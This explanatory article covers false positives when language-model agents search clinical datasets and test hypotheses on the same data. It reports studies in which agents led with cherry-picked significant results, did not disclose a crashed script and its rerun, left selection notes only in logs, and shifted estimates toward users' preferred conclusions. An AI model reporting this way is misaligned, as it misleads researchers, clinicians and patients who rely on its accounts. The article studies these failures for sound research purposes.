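# False findings when language models propose and test hypotheses on the same clinical data

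## How a language model proposes and tests hypotheses on one clinical dataset

Much medical research reuses data collected for another purpose. A hospital records diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results to treat its patients, and years later a researcher uses the records to check whether people who took a certain drug had more strokes than similar people who did not. Such a study used to take a clinician, a programmer and a statistician weeks or months. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now do most of the work in about an hour if it has the files and permission to run code. A model used this way is called an agent because it works through many steps, opening files, writing and running programs, and reading the output to choose its next action.

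Some agents start from a question that a person wrote, while others look through the data and come up with the question themselves. These agents usually test the hypothesis on the same patients whose data suggested it. The standard statistics in medical papers assume that the hypothesis did not come from the data used to test it.

### Clinical data and the usual way to test a hypothesis

Electronic health records are the biggest source of clinical data. In *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (2026), Li, He and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database of 299,712 patients seen in the emergency department or intensive care units of one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Registries are narrower and collect the same items on everyone with a given disease or procedure, often from many clinics. Surveys such as the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey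 (NHANES) question and examine a sample of people chosen to represent the whole country.

In all three, doctors gave a drug to the people who seemed to need it, so those who took it already differed from those who did not. Clinical trials remove that difference by assigning treatment at random, but randomisation does not prevent the false findings that arise when a researcher tries thirty outcomes and picks one.

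To test a hypothesis on records, a researcher first decides who belongs in the study (the cohort), when follow-up starts, what counts as taking the drug, what counts as the outcome, and which other differences to adjust for, such as age or earlier illness. The researcher then runs a regression, which estimates how the outcome varies with the drug while holding the listed differences constant. Gim (2026), in *Development of an LLM Framework for Clinical Hypothesis Testing using Multimodal Data*, broke down the work in one such project, a registry study of eye pressure after cataract surgery and later glaucoma. Turning the hypothesis into a precise cohort and writing the database queries to extract it took more than half the time. The statistics were routine, since all eight studies that Gim compared used some form of regression. The researcher's judgement goes into the small choices made before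 the regression, many of which can change the result.

### P-values and an invented registry

In an invented example, a hospital registry covers 40,000 patients, 40 drugs and 25 outcomes such as stroke, kidney injury and hip fracture. Pairing every drug with every outcome gives 1,000 possible hypotheses.

Suppose a researcher decides, before looking at any outcome, to compare 1,000 patients who took one blood-pressure drug with 1,000 similar patients who did not, and to count kidney injuries. The counts come out at 72 and 50. Two groups would rarely have identical counts even if the drug did nothing to the kidneys, so the researcher works out how often chance alone would open a gap of 22 or more in either direction. It would do so about 4 times in 100. That is the p-value, 0.04: the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen, if there were no effect and the researcher had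 fixed the test in advance. (It is not a 4% chance that the drug is harmless, which is a common misreading.)

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below 0.05, the significance threshold. At this threshold, a test of a drug with no effect will still give a significant result about one time in twenty. Such a result is called a false positive.

If the researcher had picked this pair after looking at the counts for all 1,000, the calculation would still give a p-value of 0.04, but it would no longer have its defined meaning, which requires a test fixed in advance. Searching data for hypotheses that look worth testing is called exploration. In confirmation, the researcher fixes both the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the outcomes of the patients in the test.

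### The loop, step by step

An agent asked for findings from the registry begins with the data dictionary, which lists the variables with a line of explanation for each. It has not yet seen any patient's outcome, but the layout of the file already influences what it proposes. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, gave Claude a dataset on 7,802 eyes under treatment for macular degeneration, together with its dictionary, and asked for new research questions in nine separate runs. Six of the 18 questions concerned the most prominent variable in the file, which recorded whether the eye had received the full initial course of injections.

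Next the agent computes summaries. This helps because a model that proposes hypotheses from general knowledge alone will often propose ones the data cannot test. In economics, *HLER* (2026) reported that the share of infeasible hypotheses fell from 59% to 13% when the model was first shown an audit and statistical profile of the dataset. But this is also the first point where results can influence the choice of hypothesis. A count of how many patients took each drug reveals little about the results, but a table of kidney injuries by drug amounts to 40 of the registry's 1,000 comparisons without the p-values. The agent in *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) draws correlation heatmaps and pair plots before it does any modelling. It fits prediction models, where other safeguards apply. An agent that proposed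 a hypothesis from such a plot and then tested it on the same patients would be making what statisticians call double use of data.

The agent then states a hypothesis and builds the cohort. Small decisions at this step can go unnoticed. Wu and colleagues found the same boundary-condition error in six of the nine runs where Claude wrote its own analysis plan, and it dropped 184 of 5,978 eyes from one analysis. When the variables come from free-text notes, the model also introduces errors in reading the notes.

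Cohort building is a second point at which a model can return to the data. *TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that uses hospital records to help design clinical trials. If the cohort is too small, one agent suggests looser entry criteria. This is fairly harmless, because cohort size contains no information about which patients improved. The system can also compute the treatment effect under many combinations of entry criteria and report which criteria move it towards or away from significance. Another agent considers that report when deciding which criteria to keep, so patients' outcomes help determine who is included in the cohort.

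The loop is most open to false findings when the system revises its analysis after a test. When TrialGenie finds no significant effect in the whole cohort, its statistician agent can ask its clinician agent for a variable and a cut-off, split the patients there, and run the analysis again in each group. Doctors do need to know whether a drug works better in sicker patients. The system also stops if several splits find nothing, but this only limits how long a failed search continues. If a subgroup does show a significant effect, its p-value does not reflect that the system searched for it because the planned test had failed.

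AutoDiscovery goes further and uses the results of its tests to choose what to test next. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) opened it to researchers in February 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), it starts from a dataset without a research question. It asks a language model several times how likely a hypothesis is, runs the analysis, asks again given the result, and treats the size of the change as "surprise". It then generates more hypotheses similar to those that gave surprising results. In a breast cancer dataset, the system tested whether mutations in two genes, PIK3CA and TP53, occur together less often than chance would predict. The model's estimate rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and the system went on to test related hypotheses. One run can test up to 500 hypotheses, so two runs could test as many as the invented registry has drug-outcome pairs.

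Last, the agent writes up the results and chooses what to include. In one of Wu and colleagues' runs, the script crashed and the results came from a corrected rerun. The agent did not disclose this, and a reader could not have noticed it from the finished text. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) states more generally that neither existing agents nor the researchers using them can readily trace which hypotheses the agents considered and which tests they ran.

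### What three systems leave to the model

The first full version of this loop in medicine was data-to-paper, described in *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024). It used ChatGPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so its results no longer show what current models can do, but its design is still a clear example. The system takes a dataset and its description through 17 steps, from data exploration to a finished paper, including setting a research goal, planning the tests and writing the analysis code. In "open-goal" mode the model chooses the hypothesis, and in "fixed-goal" mode a person supplies it.

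Ifargan and colleagues ran the open-goal mode five times on a US health survey with 253,680 respondents. Each run took about an hour, and the five papers tested five different hypotheses. They also ran it five times on a dataset of Twitter interactions in Congress, and eight of the ten papers contained no major error. Those checks covered whether the analysis was right for its hypothesis, but not how the hypothesis was chosen. In each run, the model had explored the data before choosing a hypothesis to test on the same respondents. The system could not pursue follow-up questions, so a test result did not start a new search within a run. Somebody could still search across runs by running the system five times and publishing the best paper. Ifargan and colleagues name p-hacking, the practice of searching for significant results and presenting them as predicted, as a risk of such tools.

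LATCH, the system at the centre of Gim's thesis, gives the language model a much smaller role. A person writes the hypothesis in ordinary language. The model turns it into a structured plan, matches each concept to a variable in the database, and writes the query that extracts the cohort. Fixed code then runs the statistics and produces a report with every intermediate step. The model sees descriptions of the variables but not the patients' data. In *An LLM-assisted framework for accelerated and verifiable clinical hypothesis testing*, Gim, Gim and colleagues (2026) used LATCH to reproduce 20 published diabetes studies in 3 to 15 minutes each. Sixteen reproductions matched the original study on every measure Gim applied, and four matched in part.

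Those 20 studies had unusually clear methods, which the prompts spelled out. Li, He and colleagues set a harder task, in which agents wrote all the code themselves from the published methods of 162 MIMIC-IV studies. The best agent, which used a 2025 model, matched all the main results in 39.9% of the studies. The scoring and the databases differ, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide to how much LATCH's fixed statistics help.

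LATCH never shows the model any results, so they cannot influence the model's choices. The user does see them, and can read a report, reword the hypothesis and submit it again within a few minutes, which lets the results shape the next hypothesis. Gim also used LATCH for exploratory analyses of new questions, and labels them as hypothesis-generating.

*An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* (Bellucci, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes MedCP, a September 2026 system that connects language models to the de-identified records of more than six million patients at the University of California, San Francisco, and to a database of known links between genes, drugs and diseases. The model writes a query, reads the resulting table, plans the next query, and writes Python code when it needs a regression. MedCP logs every query. Two experts scored the system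 on 100 test questions, using a scale from 0 to 2, and the better of the two models averaged 1.27. Frequent errors included wrong time windows and wrong denominators, which can change an estimate without any visible sign.

In one study, Bellucci and colleagues used the system to find 208 patterns of autoimmune and neurological diseases occurring together, which could suggest hypotheses about shared biology. In another, they used it to repeat published studies under a protocol that fixes the main comparison, the start of follow-up and the entry criteria before any data leave the database. One of the repeated studies compared dementia risk on two diabetes drugs. The repeat had only 25 cases of dementia. The rate was 29% lower on one drug, with a p-value of 0.39, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. They considered this compatible with the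 original study, which had found no difference in more than 16,000 matched pairs.

### Exploration is legitimate

Searching a dataset for hypotheses is still legitimate. Medicine needs new hypotheses, and existing data are an inexpensive source of them. Developers of the most open-ended systems often say plainly that the output is preliminary. Ai2 calls AutoDiscovery's results possible research directions. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) presents an agent that finds many hypotheses in one dataset and describes those hypotheses as candidates that need independent validation.

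In a 2026 breast cancer project, researchers properly tested a finding on different data from the data that produced it. AutoDiscovery searched The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data, and flagged signs of stronger immune activity than doctors expected in lobular breast cancer, a subtype long thought unresponsive to immunotherapy. Ai2 (2026) reported in August that researchers then checked the finding in a separate set of patients and in laboratory analysis of tumour samples. Only a trial can show whether immunotherapy helps women with this subtype.

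A result found by searching a dataset becomes misleading when it is reported as though it had confirmed an earlier hypothesis. One of the five health-survey papers from data-to-paper concludes that there is a "significant inverse relationship" between eating fruit and vegetables and having diabetes. The association is probably real, since there were a quarter of a million respondents and the idea is unsurprising. But the model had explored data from those same respondents before it settled on the hypothesis, and readers can't tell from the word "significant" which came first.

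## Why searching one dataset produces false findings

Anyone who searches a dataset runs a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive with each test, and then usually reports a test that came out significant.

### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose an agent tests m drug-outcome pairs at the 0.05 threshold, and none of the drugs has any effect. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one gives no hint about the others, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one false positive is what remains:

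1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

If a dataset contains no real effects and each independent test uses a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% with one test, 51% with 14, 64% with 20 and 95% with 60. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate, where the family is all the tests from which a reported result could have come. An agent can fit 60 regressions in a few minutes, so it will nearly always have something to report from such data.

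Tests on the same patients are rarely independent. People with kidney injury also have more heart failure and longer hospital stays, so if a few more frail patients happen to receive a drug, it will look harmful on several outcomes at once. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive, down to 5% if the tests are copies of one another. The average number of false positives stays at 5% of the tests, but they are more likely to occur together.

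He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, give an idea of how much this matters. They took experiments with random assignment and no true effect, and let eleven language models revise their analysis over ten rounds, each time after seeing the estimate. The models ended up reporting an effect in 11.1% of experiments, against 7.5% for their first analysis. Ten independent tests would have given 40%. All ten analyses compared the same two groups and differed mainly in the background variables they adjusted for, so their results moved together. (The models may also not always have reported their most significant attempt.)

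Correlation also weakens the common reassurance that a finding holds up under twenty variants of the analysis. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses a simple model in which every pair of results has the same correlation ρ, so n results carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, twenty variants carry as much information as about 1.1 independent results.

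### The registry: 1,000 pairs and 50 real effects

Suppose that 50 of the registry's 1,000 drug-outcome pairs reflect real effects, and that the agent has an 80% chance of detecting each one (the power of the test). If the agent tests every pair once at the 0.05 threshold, it will detect 40 of the real effects on average. It will also get significant results for 5% of the 950 pairs with no effect, which is 47.5 on average. About 54% of its 87.5 expected findings will therefore be false, even if it makes no mistakes.

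Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, put the same calculation in general form. Let R be the ratio of real to absent relationships among those that a field tests, here 50/950 or 0.053. The share of significant findings that are true is then

power × R / (power × R + threshold)

which for the registry is 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.05), or 46%. A finding is more likely true than false only if power times R exceeds the threshold.

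*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a simpler form of this calculation. A significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the ratio of power to the significance threshold. Here that ratio is 16, so a significant result raises the odds for a pair in the registry from 1:19 to 16:19.

Pauker's version helps explain why it matters whether a hypothesis came before the search or out of it. The 40,000 patient records and the factor of 16 are the same in both cases, but the starting odds are different. A doctor who tests one drug on one outcome because laboratory work and case reports point that way might start from even odds, and a significant result takes that hypothesis to 16 to 1, or 94%. A pair that the agent picked only because it was significant starts from the odds of the whole pool.

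The 54% depends on the assumptions, and the table shows how far it moves when they change.

| What happens in the registry | Real effects found | False positives | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test per pair, 50 real effects | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
| One test per pair, 200 real effects | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 50 real effects, and bias turns 10% of non-significant results into findings | 41 | 138 | 77% |
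| 50 real effects, 14 independent analyses per pair, any significant one reported | 50 | 487 | 91% |
| 50 real effects, analyses repeated until one is significant | 50 | 950 | 95% |

The second row is the optimistic case, in which one in five of the agent's hypotheses is right. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) recounts the long-standing criticism that Ioannidis's assumptions were too pessimistic. The third row includes his model's bias term, which is the share of analyses that would have found nothing without bias but still end up as findings. Flexible definitions and selective reporting contribute to this bias, and in hospital records so does doctors' tendency to give drugs to sicker people. Much of the pessimism comes from this term. Ioannidis estimated that a finding from a well-powered exploratory study has about a 20% chance of being true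 in a field with one real relationship for every ten absent ones. Without bias, his formula gives 62%.

In the last row, the share of true findings has fallen to 5%, the same as the share of hypotheses that were true before testing. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves this limit for a researcher who tries another specification after every null result and never publishes the nulls. Significance then carries no information about whether a hypothesis is true, because every hypothesis eventually reaches it.

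Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis that more claims are false than many people suspect, but found "a degree of circularity" in his proof. They argued that under his model even a good study is not very persuasive. They have a point about strong results. With a cut-off of 0.05, a p-value of 0.04 counts the same as one of 0.0001. If the agent counted only p-values below 0.001, it would find about 16 of the registry's real effects and one false one. Ioannidis (2007) answered that his equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

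Genetics is an example of a field where researchers tested many relationships and few were real. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of them three or more times, and only six of those replicated consistently. The causes of the failures included chance, low statistical power and selective publication.

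### A single test can still be the result of a search

So far we have been able to count the tests. In practice the count is often unclear, and even an exact count can be misleading.

False findings arise partly because one hypothesis can be analysed in many ways. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, examined four choices researchers often have: which of two outcome measures to use, whether to add a few more participants, whether to adjust for sex, and whether to drop one of the experimental conditions. A researcher who used the flexibility in all four could get a false positive about 60% of the time, as often as with 18 independent tests. They attributed this to ambiguity about the right choice combined with a wish for a significant result, not to ill intent.

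Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that the problem exists even if the researcher runs only one test. In their example, Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test with questions set in either a health-care or a military context, and the theory is that context matters. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory, because men may be more ideological, and so would one found only among women, because women may be more sensitive to context. A researcher who sees the pattern among men and tests it there has run one test, but would have run a different one, for an equally good reason, if the data had come out differently.

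An agent working on the registry can easily do the same. It prints a table of kidney injuries by drug, sex and age group and notices an excess among men over 70. It then recalls that older kidneys clear drugs slowly and runs a single regression, so it could truthfully report that it ran one test.

Gelman and Loken argue that a study can be criticised for analyses that nobody ran, though they concede this may seem unfair. They point out that a p-value already refers to data that never occurred, in imaginary repetitions of the study, and that calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done in each repetition. If the analysis would have changed with the data, the ordinary calculation does not apply, because it assumes the same analysis every time.

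*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. An agent can report one of two analyses, A or B. A tests for an effect that does not exist, and its test is valid. If A's p-value is p, the agent reports A with probability 1 − p and otherwise reports B, so it is more likely to report A when p is small.

Across 10,000 datasets of this kind, A's p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1 because the test is valid, so 500 would fall at or below 0.05. The agent would report A in half of the datasets, or 5,000. In the 500 where A is significant, its p-value averages 0.025, so the agent would report A in 97.5% of them, or 487.5. A reader who sees only the reports of A would therefore find 487.5 significant results out of 5,000, or 9.75%, nearly double the test's nominal 5% false positive rate.

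The true p-value for a reported A is 2p − p², so the kidney comparison's 0.04 would become 0.078. This can happen even if the agent computes no p-value before choosing, since a plot of the gap between the groups would steer it just as well. Checking the code would not reveal the problem. In simulations, Gunsilius and colleagues ran programs written by real agents on fresh datasets with no effects, and the programs gave false positives 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about the expected rate.

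An agent can't reliably fix this by counting its own tests and adjusting for them, because the count is unstable. Gunsilius and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol for the most statistically compelling finding in a study of minimum wages and restaurant jobs. In one run it counted 26 specifications. In 200 further runs on the same data with the treatment labels shuffled, the count ranged from 12 to 1,252. When they reran the agent on parts of the original data, it chose an analysis outside the list of 26 between 25% and 36% of the time. The standard corrections assume that the set of tests was fixed before anyone looked at the data, so the set has to include the analyses the agent would have run if the data had been different.

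### Why effects found by searching are also too large

Searching distorts the size of an effect as well as its p-value. The kidney comparison showed 22 excess injuries among the 1,000 patients on the drug. Suppose the drug really causes 10 extra injuries per 1,000. With groups of this size, chance typically moves the observed excess by about 10 in either direction (its standard error), and the excess must reach about 20 to be significant. Any significant finding of harm would therefore be at least about twice the true effect. About one such study in six would find significant harm, and the average excess among those studies would be about 25.

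Statistically significant results exaggerate real effects most when studies are too small to detect those effects reliably. When a study has 80% power, its significant estimates are only about 12% too large on average.

If the drug does nothing, the entire estimate is exaggeration. Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate that the largest of 100 independent null results is typically about 2.3 standard errors above zero, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.1. In groups of 1,000 patients, the worst-looking of 100 harmless drugs would therefore show around 23 extra kidney injuries, slightly more than the 22 in the example.

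A researcher who designs a follow-up study to detect an excess of 22, when the true excess is 10, will recruit about a fifth of the patients needed and will probably miss the effect. Confidence intervals, the ranges around an estimate that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, are also unreliable after a search. In an example from He and colleagues, a migraine trial shows no overall effect, and an analyst divides the data by age and sex until one subgroup shows a benefit. The ordinary interval for that subgroup doesn't account for the repeated divisions, so it will miss the true effect more than 5% of the time.

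Ioannidis argued that when a field has no real effects to find, the size of its reported effects measures its bias. In his example, no nutrient affects the risk of some tumour, yet the literature links 60 nutrients to it, with risks 1.2 to 1.4 times higher at one end of intake than at the other. Among fields with no real effects, the one that reports the largest effects has the worst bias.

### Selection and leakage

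In the examples so far, the distortion comes from selection, because someone chose what to report after seeing the results. Leakage is a different fault, in which information about the test data reaches the step that forms the hypothesis or builds the variables. Kamitani and Shirakawa compare selection to going fishing dozens of times and showing only the biggest catch, and leakage to stocking the pond beforehand, so that even a single trip proves nothing.

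Suppose the researcher running the registry sets aside 10,000 patients for the final test. The agent has to define kidney injury from laboratory values. It tries several cut-offs on all 40,000 patients, including those 10,000, and keeps the one that best separates people on the drug from people off it. Then it runs one test, planned in advance, on the 10,000. The p-value is too small because the agent used the same patients to choose the definition of the outcome. Correcting for the number of tests would not help, because there was only one.

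Kamitani and Shirakawa add both leakage and selection to the formula from the start of this section. Leakage raises the risk of each test from 0.05 to (1 − λ) × 0.05 + λ × r, where λ is the degree of leakage and r is the chance that a contaminated analysis comes out positive when there is no effect. With a λ of 0.2 and an r of 0.8, the risk per test is 20%. Selection raises m, and a written plan can bring it down to one, but the risk per test stays at 20%.

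Selection and leakage need different remedies. Picking the best result, checking repeatedly as data accumulate, and inventing a hypothesis after seeing the result are all forms of selection, which preregistration and correction for multiple tests can address. Leakage occurs when the same data are used to shape the variables and then to test them. Correction cannot fix this, so the finding has to be verified on independent data. Reserving a set of patients protects against both problems if the agent does not use their data until the final test. Leakage returns if the agent prepares the variables on all the patients together, and selection returns if it goes back to the reserved patients for another try.

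In a real project, it can be hard to tell whether correcting for multiple tests is enough. If an agent could only have chosen among the 1,000 pairs, with one fixed analysis for each, correcting for 1,000 tests accounts for its choice, even if it picked the pair from a plot. If it can also redefine outcomes, redraw the cohort and split it into subgroups in response to what it sees, nobody can list every possible analysis, and testing the hypothesis on new patients is safer.

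### What a language model changes

These problems predate language models, but searching used to take a researcher weeks. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents each fit 100 models over ten rounds and report one. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a user who dislikes the answer can easily ask again.

Most of the variants are also defensible. Miao and colleagues gave pairs of agents the same data and question but opposite prior beliefs, for example about whether coffee is good for health, which the agents studied in NHANES. No agent was told to reach a particular result. The two sides were nearly identical in the first round, drifted apart as they chose what to try next, and moved further apart when they picked what to report. Reviewers then read a summary of each analysis about as detailed as a published paper.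 An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. Reviewers who judge only the reported analysis cannot see the other analyses the agent tried.

A language model can also supply a good reason for whatever it found. In the part of that study about immigration and support for the welfare state, two agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same negative estimate. One treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support. The other attributed it to differences between countries, then added more adjustments. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, set up a similar contest on vitamin D and depression, also with NHANES data. They told each agent which answer to look for and instructed both to stay within defensible methods. One reported a small protective association (p = 0.0006)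 and the other reported no association (p = 0.855). Fa and Culjak contrast this with writing software, where an agent has to discard a program that fails its tests. Another regression on old data rarely rules anything out, so more analysis can increase the number of plausible explanations.

When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the assigned beliefs no longer made the results diverge. In the minimum-wage study, Sonnet 5.5 looked at about 30 estimates but declined to lead with the strongest, writing that reporting the one with the lowest p-value would make the evidence seem stronger than it was. A more ordinary request, however, still led to selective reporting. Asked for the "most compelling finding" for a policy brief, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate",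 after noting in its log that the extra regressions were only a "breadth check".

That note was in the log, so a user who reads only the final report would never see it. In simulated trials with no real effects, Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents often corrected for the number of tests they had run but never gave the corrected p-value as their headline finding. Depending on the model, 31% to 85% of the reports with a significant result opened without any concrete reason to doubt it.

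## How often language models report effects that do not exist

A researcher must know which effects in the data are real to count an agent's false findings. The easiest way to count them is to simulate a trial in which the treatment has no effect, give the agent the data and see what it reports.

### Simulated trials with no effect

In November 2026 Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an invented employment-support programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, half of them assigned at random to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt, psychological distress and self-rated health, each at 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of them, so every significant result was a false positive.

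The agents received the data, a codebook that fixed the type of regression, and a realistic request from a team that needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". They could explore freely, comparing outcomes, follow-up times and groups of participants. They had to report the uncertainty and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, but no one asked them for a small p-value.

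The four agents, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, had a significant result in 54 to 98 trials out of 100. An agent that tested one outcome chosen in advance would have had a significant result in about 5.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Reports that led with one and opened without a concrete reason to doubt it | Median number of tests stated, in reports with a significant lead |
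|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 83% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 62% | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 23% | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 19% | 378 |

The third column combines the paper's figures for how often an agent led with a significant result and how often the first 800 characters of such a report gave no concrete reason for doubt. Calling the finding exploratory did not count as a reason. Sonnet and Opus did much better on this measure because more than half of their reports that led with a significant result included a statement that the finding failed a correction or could be chance. Readers of an Opus report will be misled about one time in five if they read the whole opening, and about half the time if they only copy the p-value into a spreadsheet.

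Nine outcomes at two times make 18 possible tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would give a false positive 60% of the time, but the outcomes are correlated, so the rate here is lower. Luna's rate of 98% is what you would expect from about 76 independent tests. It could reach that rate because it could also split the participants into groups and choose which background variables to adjust for. Opus reported the most tests but led with a significant result least often. If it ran that many tests in every trial, it must usually have found a significant result and often led with something else. The rate therefore depends on which result an agent leads with as well as on how many results it produces.

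Letting models choose the outcome probably increases false positives a great deal. False positives rose far less in He and colleagues' experiments, where the models mainly varied the adjustments, although those experiments also used different models and prompts.

These agents did roughly what the request encouraged. A graduate student with the same instructions might have done no better, but Gunsilius and colleagues had no human comparison group. All four agents also got the same wording, so the experiment can't show how much a neutral request would have lowered the rates.

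They also tested Luna on 99 trials in which the programme raised employment at 12 months by 6.2 percentage points, an effect that a planned test would detect about 80% of the time. The gain carried over into hours, earnings and training. Luna led with a significant result in every trial, but in 12 of them Luna had picked an outcome that the programme did not affect. With a larger effect of 9.6 points, this happened in only one of 99 trials. Searching for the most striking result therefore tends to find a real effect when a large one exists.

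But a significant result from an agent that searches is almost no evidence that such an effect exists. In the registry, a significant result from a planned test multiplied the odds of a real effect by 16. That calculation used a false positive rate of 5%, which must be replaced by the agent's own rate when the agent searches. Luna reported a significant result in 100% of the trials with a real effect and 98% of the trials without one, so its significant results multiply the odds by only 1.02. For Opus, the factor is at most 1.9.

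### Real studies with the treatment shuffled

Simulated data might be too tidy, or might lead an agent into errors that real data would not. So Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test on data from three published studies. One was a randomised trial of a wellness programme at a large employer, with health screenings, an online risk assessment and classes on exercise, nutrition and stress. Another tested whether a video about long-term finances affected mothers who worked in schools. For these two, the researchers kept every participant's answers but shuffled the record of who had received the treatment. The third was an online survey of consumers, to which they added an invented treatment that nobody had received.

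The team made 34 shuffled versions of each study and gave them to Luna with almost the same request as before. The shuffled data kept their real gaps and correlations, but any link between the new labels and the outcomes could come only from chance. To keep Luna from recognising the studies, the team renamed the variables, changed the years and removed proper names. They then searched the logs of all their sessions for the studies' titles and authors and found none.

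Luna led with a significant result in all 34 versions of the wellness trial, 33 of the 34 versions of the mothers' study and 32 of the 34 consumer surveys. The counts are small enough that a true rate of 92% would still give 34 out of 34 about one time in twenty. Luna also had the highest rate of the four agents in the simulated trials, so its 100% in the wellness trial is not a good estimate of the rate for Opus. The three studies do show that real, messy data do not protect against the problem.

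The wellness trial is the closest to medicine of the zero-effect tests here, because employees reported on their health one and two years after joining, as patients do in many registries.

### Asking for a particular answer

In the experiments so far nobody wanted a particular answer. Users often do, and several groups have varied how openly they say so.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, gave two coding agents four published political science datasets whose original results were null or nearly so. Over 640 sessions, they varied the research framing and how hard the user pressed for significance. According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary requests and refused a direct demand for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct. But when the user described the same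 search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried many specifications and inflated their estimates, more so in studies whose design left more choices open.

That last result is more relevant to hospital records than the refusals are. A randomised trial fixes the comparison groups before the analysis, but analysts of hospital records make that choice and many others themselves, so they have more possible analyses to search. The disguised request is also an ordinary one, since reviewers at medical journals routinely ask for a range of alternative analyses, and a researcher could pass that request to an agent in good faith.

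In their own experiment, Balani and Panda gave a model a finished table of statistics instead of a dataset, so it could not search for results and could change only how it described them. Each table showed a real effect, an apparent effect that a background variable explained, a solid null result, or a null result from only 24 observations. The instructions were neutral, asked the model to be honest, told it to look only for flaws, or told it to make the strongest possible case that the findings mattered. Each of the 16 combinations of table and instruction was run 30 times, and a second model judged the 480 responses against the correct interpretation.

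The model almost never invented an effect. Only 5 of the 480 responses presented a result more favourably than the data allowed. When told to build the strongest case from the solid null result, the model kept the correct conclusion in all 30 runs, although its tone shifted in 27 of them. It was also never misled by the background variable, but the table flagged that result as failing a robustness check. Hospital data have no such flag. These results suggest that the false findings in the simulated trials arose mostly from choosing among results, and much less from misdescribing a given one.

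The model made the opposite kind of error. When told to be brutally critical of a real effect, it doubted the effect in 29 of 30 runs. When given the small null result and told to find significance, it usually declined to claim an effect but called the study credible evidence that there was none, which 24 observations cannot support. This mistake matters to doctors too, because a safety study with 25 cases of dementia, like the one that Bellucci and colleagues repeated with MedCP, can't show that a drug is harmless.

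Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with another, so the true effects were known. After the merger, prices rose by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and did not change in three other departments. Fourteen models analysed the data, most of them 30 times under each of three requests: to determine the effect, to show that mergers raise prices, or to show that they do not.

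The user's stated wish changed the estimates of the best-performing models. When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller increases than they did under the neutral request. A wish to show a rise tended to push estimates up. Across the 14 models, the most accurate under the neutral request often shifted the most. Part of this pattern may come from how the stability score is calculated. The score divides by the model's neutral estimate, which for an accurate model is close to zero in the three unaffected departments, so small shifts there have a large effect on the score.

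The merger data concern prices, but a company puts the same kind of pressure on a clinical analysis when it asks an agent to show that its drug does not raise the risk of kidney injury. An estimate shrunk to satisfy that request would hide a real harm.

### Many agents on one dataset

Other experiments copy the design of studies in which dozens of human teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. Researchers give many agents the same question and measure how much their answers vary. Usually nobody knows the true answer, so these studies cannot give a false-positive rate, but they do show how easily someone could obtain a preferred conclusion.

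The largest study is *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026). They collected 4,946 runs from four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3). The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. Each prompt gave the agent the role of one of five analysts, ranging from one who found the hypothesis implausible to one encouraged to search for support in the style of p-hacking.

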